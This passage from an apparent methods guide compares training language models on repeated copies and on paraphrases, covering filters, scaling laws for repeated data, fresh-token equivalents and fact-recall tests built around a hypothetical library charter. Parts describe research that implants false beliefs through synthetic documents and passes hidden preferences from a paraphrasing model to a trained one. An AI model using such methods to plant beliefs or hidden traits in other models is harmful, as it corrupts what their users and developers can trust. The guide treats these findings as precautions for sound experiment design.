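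A filter for clarity or grammar can favour the varied arm instead. If the judge removes clumsy paraphrases but leaves clumsy originals in the copies arm, the varied arm is better written. Any test of writing quality therefore has to apply to the originals too, and an original that fails should be removed along with its paraphrases.

Strict filters also tend to reduce variety. The paraphrases that score highest for similarity are usually the ones that change the fewest words, so a high enough threshold would leave the experiment comparing copies with near-copies. Judging each statement individually is safer than setting a threshold for overall similarity. The experimenter can also measure how many words the paraphrases share with their sources before and after filtering, and loosen the filter if the overlap rises sharply.

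### How small changes alter a value

A changed date is simply wrong, and a computer can find it by matching digits. A rule can survive with every noun in place and still recommend different behaviour, as these versions of Article 4 show:

| Change | Altered version | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation | "An assistant is encouraged to report a mistake in its earlier work before going on." | Reporting is optional. |
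| Added exception | "It must report the mistake before going on, unless the mistake is trivial." | The assistant decides which mistakes count. |
| Later deadline | "It must report the mistake when it finishes the task." | Building on a known mistake is acceptable. |
| Different reason | "It must report the mistake before going on, because readers lose trust when they discover one." | Reporting matters only if somebody might find out. |

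The changed reason is the hardest to notice because the rule itself is intact. Suppose the source had explained that a library can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. That reason applies even to mistakes nobody would notice. The reason in the table suggests that such mistakes are harmless, so a model that learned it might stay silent in the cases Article 4 was written for. The list of statements should therefore include each reason, linked to the rule it supports.

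Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to such wording. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) replaced "must" and "have to" with weaker expressions such as "recommend" and "suggest". Models then inferred an obligation much less often, even where the context made the duty clear. The experiment tested how models interpret a sentence in a prompt, so it doesn't show how much they would learn from training on it.

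Paraphrasing models may also express duties differently from human writers. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI writing in several genres and found that AI text used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often. The gap was smaller for words common in formal prose, such as "must" and "cannot". The AI texts were mostly stories, essays and answers written from prompts, so the study doesn't measure how often paraphrasing changes a modal verb. Its results do suggest counting "must", "should", "may" and similar words in the originals and the paraphrases. If "should" appears half as often in the paraphrases, somebody needs to read the sentences that lost it.

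### What else the paraphrasing model contributes

Faithful paraphrases can still differ from their sources in ways that affect the results. The paraphrasing model may add outside knowledge, write more clearly, impose its own style, or happen to use the same phrases as the test. Repeating a single paraphrase controls for most of these differences, provided the repeated texts are typical of the varied ones, but it's still useful to know which differences affect the results.

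If outside knowledge were important, generators with more knowledge of a subject should produce better training texts. Lee and colleagues tested this with auxiliary views from eleven generator configurations, which differed in model family, size and reasoning effort. Across these configurations, the trained model's best accuracy on factual questions stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%. The lowest-scoring generator, gpt-oss-20B, answered 53.9% of the questions correctly itself but produced the most effective texts. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 75.8%, and training on its texts gave 40.0% accuracy.

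Across the ten generators whose accuracy was measured, the correlation between a generator's accuracy and how much models learned from its texts was −0.18. With so few generators, the 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.51, so a moderate benefit from knowledge remains possible. The narrow range of results is stronger evidence than the correlation that a generator's knowledge matters little. These results come from auxiliary views, which give a generator more room to add knowledge than paraphrases do, so outside knowledge probably matters even less for paraphrases.

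A generator can still be too weak to rewrite text accurately. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, an off-the-shelf model with about a billion weights recast web documents as questions and answers, and 57% of its outputs gave an incorrect or unsupported answer. Lee and colleagues found that strong generators aren't necessary, but the smallest generator of known size in their comparison had 12 billion weights, so their finding applies to models that can already rewrite competently.

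House style is harder to see because it doesn't show in any single text. A team at Google DeepMind had this problem in 2026 while training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits. Some of their synthetic conversations showed the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

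The team's solution was a three-step scan. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns. The software then merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns found in more than one batch. Finally, a model counts each remaining pattern in a larger sample. The team used the results to pick two common patterns, removed the examples containing each one in turn, and retrained after each removal. The share of answers that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user fell from 52% to 41%, and the share that opened with emotional reassurance fell from 26% to 20%. Scores on a test of whether the model endorsed users' delusions hardly changed. A model can therefore learn a pattern that doesn't affect the score the experimenter is watching. For the charter, the same scan could compare the originals with the paraphrases and show, for example, whether most of the paraphrases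 end with a moral.

A paraphrase can transmit preferences that no reader would find in it. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a judge scored above 0.95 for fidelity and that contained no words associated with the animal. A second judge rejected about 2% of the accepted texts, and the researchers found no systematic change of meaning. They then finetuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy finetuned on paraphrases from a model that had not been told it loved dolphins.

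The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and indistinguishable from chance for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced this kind of transfer in Llama 3.1 8B with a preference for tigers, so the effect isn't limited to one model.

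This matters most for experiments on values. If the paraphrasing model tends to admit its mistakes, its paraphrases might pass on some of that tendency even if they never mention Article 4. The risk is probably smaller in ordinary paraphrasing, since Gisler and colleagues instructed the writer to express a strong preference and used the same model as writer and learner. Evidence of transfer between different models is mixed, but choosing a paraphrasing model from a different family than the trained model is an easy precaution. The experimenter can also have the paraphrasing model rewrite the unrelated documents in the control arm. If the control model then becomes more likely to admit its mistakes, the charter can't be the reason.

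Paraphrases may also contain phrases from the test that the source lacks, especially if related models write both. The search for answer phrases by Lee and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also measured how many of the answers appeared at all:

| | Sources | 49 paraphrases | Auxiliary views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers that appear at least once | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| Inference answers that appear at least once | 51% | 56% | 51% |
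| Word pairs from inference answers that appear at least once | 71% | 78% | 77% |

For factual answers, rewriting clearly removed test phrases. For inference answers, however, the paraphrases and auxiliary views contained more of the word pairs than the sources did, contrary to Lee and colleagues' summary. Some of this increase is expected, because more text has more chances to include any given phrase, but it's still a reason to compare equal amounts of text from each arm. For the charter, the experimenter should write the test from the list of statements before seeing any paraphrases, and preferably have a person or an unrelated model word the questions.

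### Varying the input without rewriting it

Some control arms change the model's input on each pass without rewording the text. No second model writes anything, so these arms can't benefit from outside knowledge, clearer prose or a consistent style. If one of them works as well as the paraphrases, those factors aren't needed to explain the paraphrases' effect.

The simplest control changes only the formatting. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on biographies of 1,000 invented people. With one fixed biography per person, the model answered 7.1% of the questions exactly right. Putting quotation marks or brackets around the text, adding padding in front and inserting extra spaces raised this to 24.3% with the same number of training steps. Using three differently worded biographies per person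 gave 24.9%.

In this experiment, formatting changes alone achieved most of the gain that rewording did. Combining them with rewording gave 54.9%, so each contributed something, although three wordings are few and more might have made the formatting changes redundant. The advantage of rewording also depended on how the model was prepared for the test. After finetuning on sample questions, the model scored 52.8% with one wording and 54.5% with three.

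Another control, used in *KItCAT*, replaces some of the words the model reads with random ones, at new positions in each epoch, while the model still has to predict the correct next word. Keeping the target word correct is essential. When Zhu and colleagues inserted, deleted and swapped words in the training text itself, accuracy fell to zero, probably because the model learned the errors. With only the input corrupted, average accuracy across four collections of documents rose from 17.6% to 27.7%.

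On one of these collections, corruption did at least as well as a large set of paraphrases. Masking input words in the original documents gave 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased data. In a separate cost comparison, masking and tenfold paraphrasing gave similar results, 27.6% and 27.4%. Using both worked best, so paraphrases have some benefits that corruption doesn't provide.

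*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* helps explain what a corruption arm tests. Replacing 15% of the input tokens at random mainly reduced the rise in loss after a model had started to overfit. On Korean web text, it removed about a third of that rise and barely changed the lowest loss the model reached. It also makes the model's predictions vaguer, because the preceding words are less reliable. If paraphrases beat corrupted copies only at the end of training, the overfitting that corruption didn't prevent could be the reason. If they also do better when each arm is compared at its best checkpoint, protection from overfitting is a much weaker explanation.

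Researchers can also add noise to the model's early layers, where it disturbs the numbers that represent each word. *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of noise on three sets of questions. The scores are percentages of exact answers.

| Training | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 66.3 | 82.1 | 62.6 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 68.3 | 81.5 | 61.9 |
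| Learned noise | 72.5 | 84.5 | 68.4 |
| Paraphrases | 68.5 | 85.5 | 64.9 |

Random noise nearly matched paraphrases on one set but didn't help on the other two, so a general benefit of noise can't explain the paraphrase results on those two. The learned noise did better, but it's a poor control because Kang and colleagues trained the noise generator to imitate the effect of real paraphrases on the model's internal activity. Its success may therefore come from information about paraphrasing.

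The controls rule out different explanations when paraphrases still do better:

| Control arm | What changes from pass to pass | Explanation that becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting changes | Punctuation around the text, padding and spacing | Any difference in the input is enough |
| Input corruption | Random words in the preceding text | Paraphrases only reduce overfitting |
| Random noise in early layers | The numbers that represent each word | Any noise during training is enough |

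For the charter, formatting changes such as added brackets and spaces are the best control to run first, because they keep every statement and add few tokens. If they are applied to the original documents, though, the varied arm still has the advantage of a paraphrasing model's prose. The experimenter can instead take one paraphrase of each document and repeat it ten times with different formatting. If a model trained on these copies scores as well as the one trained on varied paraphrases, the new wording added nothing beyond what formatting changes can achieve.

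## Converting copies and paraphrases into fresh-token equivalents

Matching every arm exactly takes a lot of work, and it may be impossible when the paraphrases already exist. Experimenters can instead let the arms differ in length and convert the extra text into fresh-token equivalents, the amount of new text, seen once, that would lower the loss as much as the repeated or paraphrased text does. If a billion copied tokens lower the loss as much as 400 million new ones, each copied token is worth 0.4 fresh tokens. Experimenters can then compare the rates for copies and paraphrases even if one arm trained on more text.

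### A scaling law for repeated text

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The usual form is

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. The formula assumes that the model sees every token once.

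Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it to repeated text by training more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion weights. They assumed that each further pass over the same text is worth a little less than the one before. After x repeats, the next one is worth about $e^{-x/R^*}$ of a pass over new text, where R* is a constant. Adding this up over r repeats of U unique tokens gives

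$$D_{\text{effective}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)\right]$$

and this effective amount replaces D in the scaling law. The fitted R* was about 15. Three repeats, or four passes in total, are then worth 0.91 fresh tokens per repeated token, and nine repeats are worth 0.75. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as r grows, so the effective amount levels off at 1 + R*, or 16 times the unique text, however long training continues. This levelling off is called saturation.

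"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" is the source of a common rule of thumb that four passes over the same data work almost as well as one pass over four times as much fresh data. The paper's largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

### Separate rates for copies and paraphrases

Qin and colleagues generalised the law so that it covers both kinds of extra text. They write D for the fresh tokens alone and D′ for the tokens derived from them, whether by copying or paraphrasing:

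$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right), \qquad r = \frac{D'}{D}$$

Here η is the average worth of a derived token in fresh tokens, and r is the amount of derived text as a multiple of the fresh text. For nine extra copies, or nine paraphrases as long as their sources, r is 9. R* is again the ceiling, the most fresh text that unlimited derived text can replace, as a multiple of D. It is no longer a constant:

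$$R^* = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

K, ρ and σ have separate fitted values for copies and paraphrases. The exponents ρ and σ are negative for both kinds of text, so derived text is worth less when the model is larger or is trained on more fresh text per weight.

Take a model with 600 million weights and 20 fresh tokens per weight, a common ratio for spending compute efficiently. That comes to 12 billion fresh tokens. With the fitted constants for copies,

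$$\ln R^* = 10.93 - 0.42\ln 20 - 0.41\ln(6\times10^8) = 10.93 - 1.26 - 8.29 = 1.38$$

so R* is 4.0. For paraphrases the same sum is 30.50 − 4.55 − 26.28 = −0.33, so R* is 0.72. At 50 million weights, the order reverses:

| Model and extra text | Ceiling R* | Worth of each extra token, r = 1 | Worth of each extra token, r = 9 | Effective data, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights, copies | 11.1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 7.2 billion |
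| 50 million weights, paraphrases | 18.2 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 8.1 billion |
| 600 million weights, copies | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 54.9 billion |
| 600 million weights, paraphrases | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 20.6 billion |

For the larger model, adding nine paraphrases of the entire original text is equivalent to adding 0.72 times as much fresh text, which helps less than a single extra copy. The predicted loss is 2.71 after one pass over the original text alone, 2.56 with the paraphrases added, and 2.38 with the copies added instead. Ten times as much fresh text would give 2.27.

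### How uncertain the rates are

The fitted law typically misses the measured loss by 2.4% for paraphrase runs, 3.5% for repetition runs and 4.3% for single-pass runs. The 8% difference between 2.56 and 2.38 is only somewhat larger than these errors.

Small changes in the exponents change the ceilings a lot. For copies, moving σ across its 95% interval (−0.55 to −0.35) with the other constants fixed would change the ceiling at 600 million weights by a factor of 57. The real uncertainty is much smaller, because the constants move together when Qin and colleagues refit the law to random resamples of their runs. At 20 tokens per weight, by their intervals, paraphrases are clearly better below about 50 million weights and copies are clearly better above about 190 million, with the estimates crossing near 94 million. The smaller model in the table is therefore at the edge of the range where paraphrases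 are clearly better. At 600 million weights, copies are clearly better once there are more than about 8 fresh tokens per weight.

The result also depends on which runs go into the fit. Qin and colleagues dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs, all of them small. With those runs included, β is 0.30 instead of 0.44. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data would then take 10 times as much fresh text instead of 4.9 times, so the same drop in loss would convert into a different number of fresh tokens.

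Chai and Xiong avoid fitting a law to the repeated runs. They train models of each size once on increasing amounts of new text and read off how much of it, U_eq, gives the same loss as a repeated run. With U unique tokens and R passes,

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{RU - U}$$

The run with two passes over 25 billion tokens, described earlier, matched a single pass over 46.2 billion new ones. Each token in the second pass was therefore worth η = (46.2 − 25)/25, or about 0.85 fresh tokens. But a change of only 0.002 bits per byte in that run's loss could move η as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12. With so much text, the loss falls very slowly, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in the token estimate. Anyone who reports a fresh-token equivalent should also report this range.

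In their main grid of models, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens per token. The average worth of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

$$R_{1/2} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{RU}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

passes, with little dependence on model size. Ten passes over 12 billion tokens with 600 million weights make 200 training tokens per weight, which puts the halfway point at 9.6 passes. For this one case, each repeated token is worth 0.75 fresh tokens under the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, just under 0.5 under Chai and Xiong's rule, and 0.40 under the law of Qin and colleagues.

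The last two estimates are close here, but the trends behind them are opposite. In Chai and Xiong's measurements, repeats keep more of their value when a model trains on more tokens per weight. With eight passes, repeats were worth nothing at 5 tokens per weight and about 0.65 at 300. In the law of Qin and colleagues, the value of repeats falls as the fresh text per weight increases. The method may explain part of this disagreement, because Chai and Xiong's trend disappeared when they inferred η from a fitted law instead of measured curves. The training settings also differed, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which limits the harm from repetition, and Chai and Xiong used none.

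### When extra copies do harm

In the laws of Muennighoff and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues, η lies between 0 and 1, so the effective data can never be less than the unique text, and the predicted loss of a repeated run can't rise above the loss after one pass. The data-matched baselines showed that real runs do exceed that loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not cover this harm from repetition and that it badly underestimates the loss of some runs, such as those with 44 passes.

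*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) handles this by counting repeated tokens at full value and adding a penalty for overfitting. In the version that Chai and Xiong fitted, the formula is

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + G\left(\frac{(R-1)N}{U}\right)^{p}$$

where G and p are further fitted constants. More passes reduce the third term and increase the fourth, so the loss can fall and then rise. On Chai and Xiong's grid, this formula had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data form. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for mixtures of repeated and general text. In its calculation, effective data increases with every repeat, so a separate rising term has to account for the increase in loss at high counts.

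When an experiment compares copies with paraphrases, an effective-data law can understate the advantage of paraphrases. The lowest value the law can assign to copies is zero (η = 0), but their true value is negative once they begin to do harm. The advantage of paraphrases may consist entirely of avoiding overfitting.

### Why one repeat count can mislead

Varying the copies can hurt at a few passes and help at more, so testing only one number of passes can mislead. Chai and Xiong kept the text the same but split its words into tokens differently each time. Compared with ordinary copies, this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four passes but lowered it by 0.022 at eight and 0.154 at sixteen.

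Damage can also peak at an intermediate number of repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, where repeated text always made up 10% of the run, a model with 34 million weights did worst when about 50,000 tokens appeared 1,400 times each. A model with 344 million weights did worst when about 4.5 million tokens appeared 155 times each. Repeating a larger pool fewer times did less damage, and repeating a smaller pool more times generally did too. A small pool probably takes little capacity to memorise, while a large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as new text.

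At the peaks, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. At 344 million weights, the worst case had the same loss as a run without repetition that used only 67% of the compute. The 67% is much less certain than the existence of a peak, because it was estimated from a curve with three constants fitted to six runs. If the copies arm is near such a peak, paraphrases could look far more valuable than they would with fewer or more copies.

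The best number of passes also depends on the kind of text. Li and colleagues found that loss was lowest after about five passes for mathematical text and after fewer passes for encyclopedia text, medical text and code. Across their settings, the best number of passes had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss a model reached on that kind of text, 0.40 with model size and 0.02 with the amount of unique text. The −0.94 correlation mostly reflects differences between these four kinds of text, so it may not hold for other kinds.

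Chai and Xiong's results seem to point the other way. They trained the same small model separately on each of seven sources, and sixteen passes raised loss more on sources with more predictable word frequencies. Loss on program code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its best value, while loss on books did not rise. The results may be compatible, because word frequencies and a model's final loss are different measures of predictability, and Li and colleagues mixed the repeated text with web text. Until somebody explains the difference, a rate measured on web text is a poor guide to legal or medical documents. For the charter, copies and paraphrases are worth comparing at three or four exposure counts, such as 3, 10 and 30.

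### What the rate for paraphrases includes

Qin and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to generate their paraphrases in the mixture of formats described earlier. Their rates therefore apply to that model and those formats, not to paraphrasing in general.

They also left out the compute needed to write the paraphrases. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, estimate this simply. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Rewriting takes about 4 operations per weight of the rewriting model for each token it writes, half of them for reading the source. With a 1.7-billion-weight rewriting model, a paraphrased token takes about 3 times as much compute as a copied one when the trained model has 600 million weights, and about 24 times as much when it has 50 million.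 In the range where paraphrases look best, nearly all the compute goes into writing them. The compute per run falls if several runs share the same paraphrases.

Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion weights or more. Roberts and colleagues tested a model with 22 billion weights, using rewrites by SmolLM2 in similar formats. Replacing 32% of the natural text with rewrites lowered the average loss over 16 text sources from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. If η were at most 1, replacing fresh tokens with derived ones could never lower the loss.

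The breakdown of the improvement explains much of the conflict. About a third of it came from one collection of program code, and SmolLM2 had trained on far more code than the web text contained. On C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the rewrites made no real difference (0.828 with them and 0.827 without). The gain seems to come largely from passing SmolLM2's knowledge to the larger model, which is useful to a developer but is little evidence about the effect of varied wording.

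In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues largely removed that advantage. Each rewriting model was the same size as the model it wrote for and had trained on the same 5 billion tokens, plus a small set of sample rewrites from a stronger model. Even counting the compute used to write the rewrites, models trained on a mixture of natural text and rewrites reached a lower loss than models trained on natural text alone, at every size up to 3 billion weights. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites grew from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. But on question-answering tests, natural text alone was still best with enough compute for up to six passes.

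The rate also depends on which model writes the text and how the text is laid out. Yu and Xiong trained their generators specifically for rewriting, and the resulting text gave a 2-billion-weight model 3.4 times as many effective tokens as repetition did. Across their settings, it was worth about three times as much as text from RePro, another rewriting method. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 32 rephrasings of each document were as good as 1.48 times as much real text. Joining each document's rephrasings into one long text, with the wording unchanged, raised that to 1.64. Both studies use repeated text as their baseline, and the megadocs study tuned its number of passes and weight decay, so these multipliers are not comparable with η.

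### Why tests of facts can disagree

Paraphrasing helped only models with 7 billion weights or more in the fact tests by Lee and colleagues, but it helps mainly small models in the law of Qin and colleagues. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million weights from scratch, while Lee and colleagues started from pretrained models with at least a billion. A small untrained model still has to learn grammar and common words, and text from a more capable writer may help with that. A pretrained model already knows these, so paraphrases can help it mainly with the new content.

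Learning a particular fact also barely changes general validation loss. Suppose one token in a validation set of 10 million depends on the date of the Ellory Charter. If training raises the probability of that token from 1% to 50%, the loss on that token falls by 3.9, but the average loss falls by 0.0000004. Chai and Xiong treat any difference below 0.002 bits per byte as unresolved. A model could therefore learn the whole charter with no visible change in validation loss, and its loss could also improve when it has learned none of the charter.

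Qin and colleagues show that validation loss predicts performance on a range of benchmarks, including trivia questions, equally well for copies and paraphrases. This supports using validation loss as a measure of general ability. But the trivia questions mostly concern facts that many web pages state, and a model learns those facts from the whole collection, whereas the charter's facts appear only in 400 documents.

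The published formula gives an absurd result for the charter, which shows how far the charter is from the data used to fit the formula. For a model with 7 billion weights and 200,000 fresh tokens, the ceiling for paraphrases is about 23 million times the number of fresh tokens. Rewordings of 400 library documents could then replace 4.5 trillion tokens of new text.

### A local rate for the charter

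The experimenter can still measure a rate that applies to the charter by using a test score instead of general loss and new charter documents instead of new web text. Suppose forty documents state Article 4. Three models train on 10, 20 and 40 of them, seeing each document once, with general text added to make every run the same length. They answer 20%, 30% and 40% of the questions about the article correctly. Another model sees ten of the documents four times each and scores 30%, the same as the model trained on 20 documents, so its 40 exposures are equivalent to 20 different documents. The rate is (20 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 0.33 new documents per extra copy. If a model instead sees ten documents in four wordings each and scores 34%, interpolating between 20 and 40 documents on a logarithmic scale gives about 26 documents and a rate of 0.55.

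With an error of 3 points in either direction, the rate for copies could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.49 and the rate for paraphrases from 0.38 to 0.75. These ranges overlap, so the experimenter would need more runs to tell the two rates apart. The conversion isn't needed to compare copies with paraphrases, since those two runs are already matched and their results differ by 4 points. It helps in deciding whether to pay someone to write more documents about the charter or just reword the existing ones.

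## Testing what the model learned about facts

Whether copies or paraphrases do better can depend on the test. Suppose a charter document contains the sentence "The federation adopted the Ellory Charter in 2031." The copies arm presents that exact sentence ten times, and the varied arm presents it once, along with nine rewordings. A model from the copies arm should be better at completing the sentence. A model from the varied arm may do better when asked what year the libraries agreed on rules for their AI assistants, even though the date appeared equally often in both arms.

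### Four kinds of test

Tests of factual knowledge differ in how far they depart from the training text. The inference example below assumes that another document says the federation will review the charter after five years.

| Test | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim completion | "The federation adopted the Ellory Charter in …" | The training sentence |
| Recall under new wording | "In what year did the libraries agree on rules for their AI assistants?" | The date, linked to the charter itself |
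| Inference from several facts | "When is the charter's first review due?" | The date, the review period and a sum |
| Use in an indirect task | "Write a script that flags catalogue records that AI assistants edited before they had written rules." | The date, although nobody asked for it |

Chang and colleagues wrote five test sentences of each of the first three kinds for every description they injected. In one copied sentence, Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", and in the reworded version it experienced "substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership". Models generally improved more on copied sentences than on reworded ones, but the gap almost disappeared when they trained on paraphrases. A test made only of copied sentences would therefore favour the copies arm. The reworded sentence is still a fairly easy test, because it keeps the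 order of ideas and the answer phrase.

A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about a fact while still assigning a statement of it a higher probability than before training. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then tested the earlier ones. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In those cases, the models still kept a median of 69% of the original gain in the log-probability of a plain statement of the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

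The same experiment shows why the timing of a test matters. After training on all twenty facts, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues then changed the training for one fact separately from the training for the ten that followed it. Varied examples of the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points, while varied examples of the first fact itself made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). A low score on a delayed test can therefore reflect damage from repeated statements of later facts, rather than how the tested fact was taught. That damage may come from larger weight changes, since 24 steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples.

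Slocum and colleagues test indirect use of a fact with three kinds of task. For the false fact about baking cakes at 450 °F, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven, to answer a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. A model that only recites the number when asked for a baking temperature would fail all three.

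### When the test resembles the training text

A model can recall a fact in one wording and fail to recall it in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a model with 410 million weights on 1,000 invented capital cities, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." After about eleven exposures to each fact, the model completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", it never gave the right answer, and four times as much training didn't help.

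Jang and colleagues then tried sixteen prompts they had fixed in advance. Average accuracy rose as more of the words just before the answer matched the training sentence, from 2% with one matching word to 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. The size of the problem varies between models. On the list entry, Llama 3.2 1B answered 5% correctly and Qwen2.5-1.5B 60%.

This gives the varied arm an advantage whenever the test resembles the paraphrases, because ten wordings offer more chances of a match than one. *User as Engram* (2026), which describes a way to store facts about individual users by editing a model's weights, contains an extreme case. When each of four facts was stored under one phrasing, the model ranked the right answer first for half of twenty other phrasings, mostly those that ended in the same words. When each fact was stored under all five of its test phrasings,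 the model ranked the right answer first every time. The perfect score shows that the method can cover phrasings known in advance, but not how well it handles new ones.

The same thing can happen by accident if one language model writes both the paraphrases and the test. Suppose the models from both arms correctly answer 80% of the questions that closely match their own training text and 40% of the rest. If 60 of 100 test questions match a text in the varied arm and only 10 match a text in the copies arm, the scores are 64% and 44%. The 20-point difference comes entirely from the choice of questions, since the two models do equally well on unfamiliar wording.

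Style can matter as well as exact words. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the technical language in their synthetic documents with everyday terms, the model's belief in the false facts fell somewhat. It fell most on a test in which the model chooses between two long, technical descriptions, one true and one false. They caution that the revision also made the documents more generic, so the mismatch in style between the documents and the test may not fully explain the drop.

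Covering more wordings helps if people will use those wordings. Questions collected from librarians would be a fair test of a charter assistant, even if some happened to match the paraphrases. Questions written by the paraphrasing model would not be, because the way it phrases questions is little evidence of what librarians will ask.

### Writing questions that favour neither arm

Writing the test from the list of statements, before seeing any paraphrases, removes the most direct source of bias. Lee and colleagues reduce bias somewhat by turning source sentences into self-contained statements for their factual test, so remembering the exact wording helps the model less. For the charter, two or three people could each word every test item independently, in different forms such as a question, an instruction and an entry to complete.

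The experimenter can then search the varied arm's training text for each question's wording, especially the words just before the answer. This search also covers the other charter arms, because the varied arm contains all the originals and paraphrases they repeat. The experimenter puts questions that share a long run of words with the training text into a separate group. If the varied arm leads only in that group, its advantage comes from covering more wordings. If it also leads on the remaining questions, the model has learned something that carries over to new questions.

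Models fail some tests because the form of the question is unfamiliar, and training that doesn't include the target facts can fix this. Jang and colleagues first trained another model on different capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained it on exactly the same statements about the new capitals as the previous model, and its accuracy on the list entry was 97.7% instead of zero. When the first stage of training covered currencies instead, in only two forms, accuracy was 90%.

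Rewording statements did not have this effect. When 5% of the new facts appeared in the five forms, accuracy on the list entry for the other facts rose to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when the same share appeared as reworded statements. This suggests that paraphrased documents won't teach a model to handle unfamiliar question forms in general. It doesn't show whether rewording a fact helps a model recall that fact, because the test didn't include the reworded facts.

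The charter experimenter can therefore give every arm the same short training on questions about unrelated subjects before the charter text. This may shrink the difference between the arms considerably, as finetuning on sample questions did in the biography experiment by Zhu and colleagues. If most of the benefit of paraphrasing disappears, a developer whose model will get such training anyway has less reason to pay for paraphrases.

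Every question also needs two reference scores from the model before training, one without the fact in its prompt and one with it. A question the model already answers without the fact can't show what training added, and a question it can't answer even with the fact tests something other than knowledge of that fact. O'Neill and colleagues measured 4% without the facts and 91% with them under lenient grading, so their questions were hard to guess but answerable by a model that had the facts.

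Unclear answers need the same treatment in every arm. Slocum and colleagues leave out answers that fit neither the true nor the false version of a fact. On one group of questions, about events after the model's training data ended, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the copies model gives 50 clear answers, 40 of them correct, and the varied model gives 90, with 63 correct. Leaving out the unclear answers gives scores of 80% and 70%, although the varied model used the fact more often. Reporting the number of clear answers and the number correct avoids this problem.

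### Direct questions can miss the effect of diversity

Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 40,000 documents each, ranging from paraphrases of one description to increasingly varied documents. Only the tests of wider integration showed a clear benefit from the extra diversity, so an experimenter who asked only direct questions would have concluded that it did not help.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact broadly. But new prompts also add information, because the model that writes the documents adds a new setting and details to each one. A set that covers many types of document might well include a safety manual for bakeries that run their ovens at 450 °F. A model trained on that manual can answer the question about bakery safety from memory, so the question is nearly direct for that model, while it is indirect for a model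 trained only on paraphrases.

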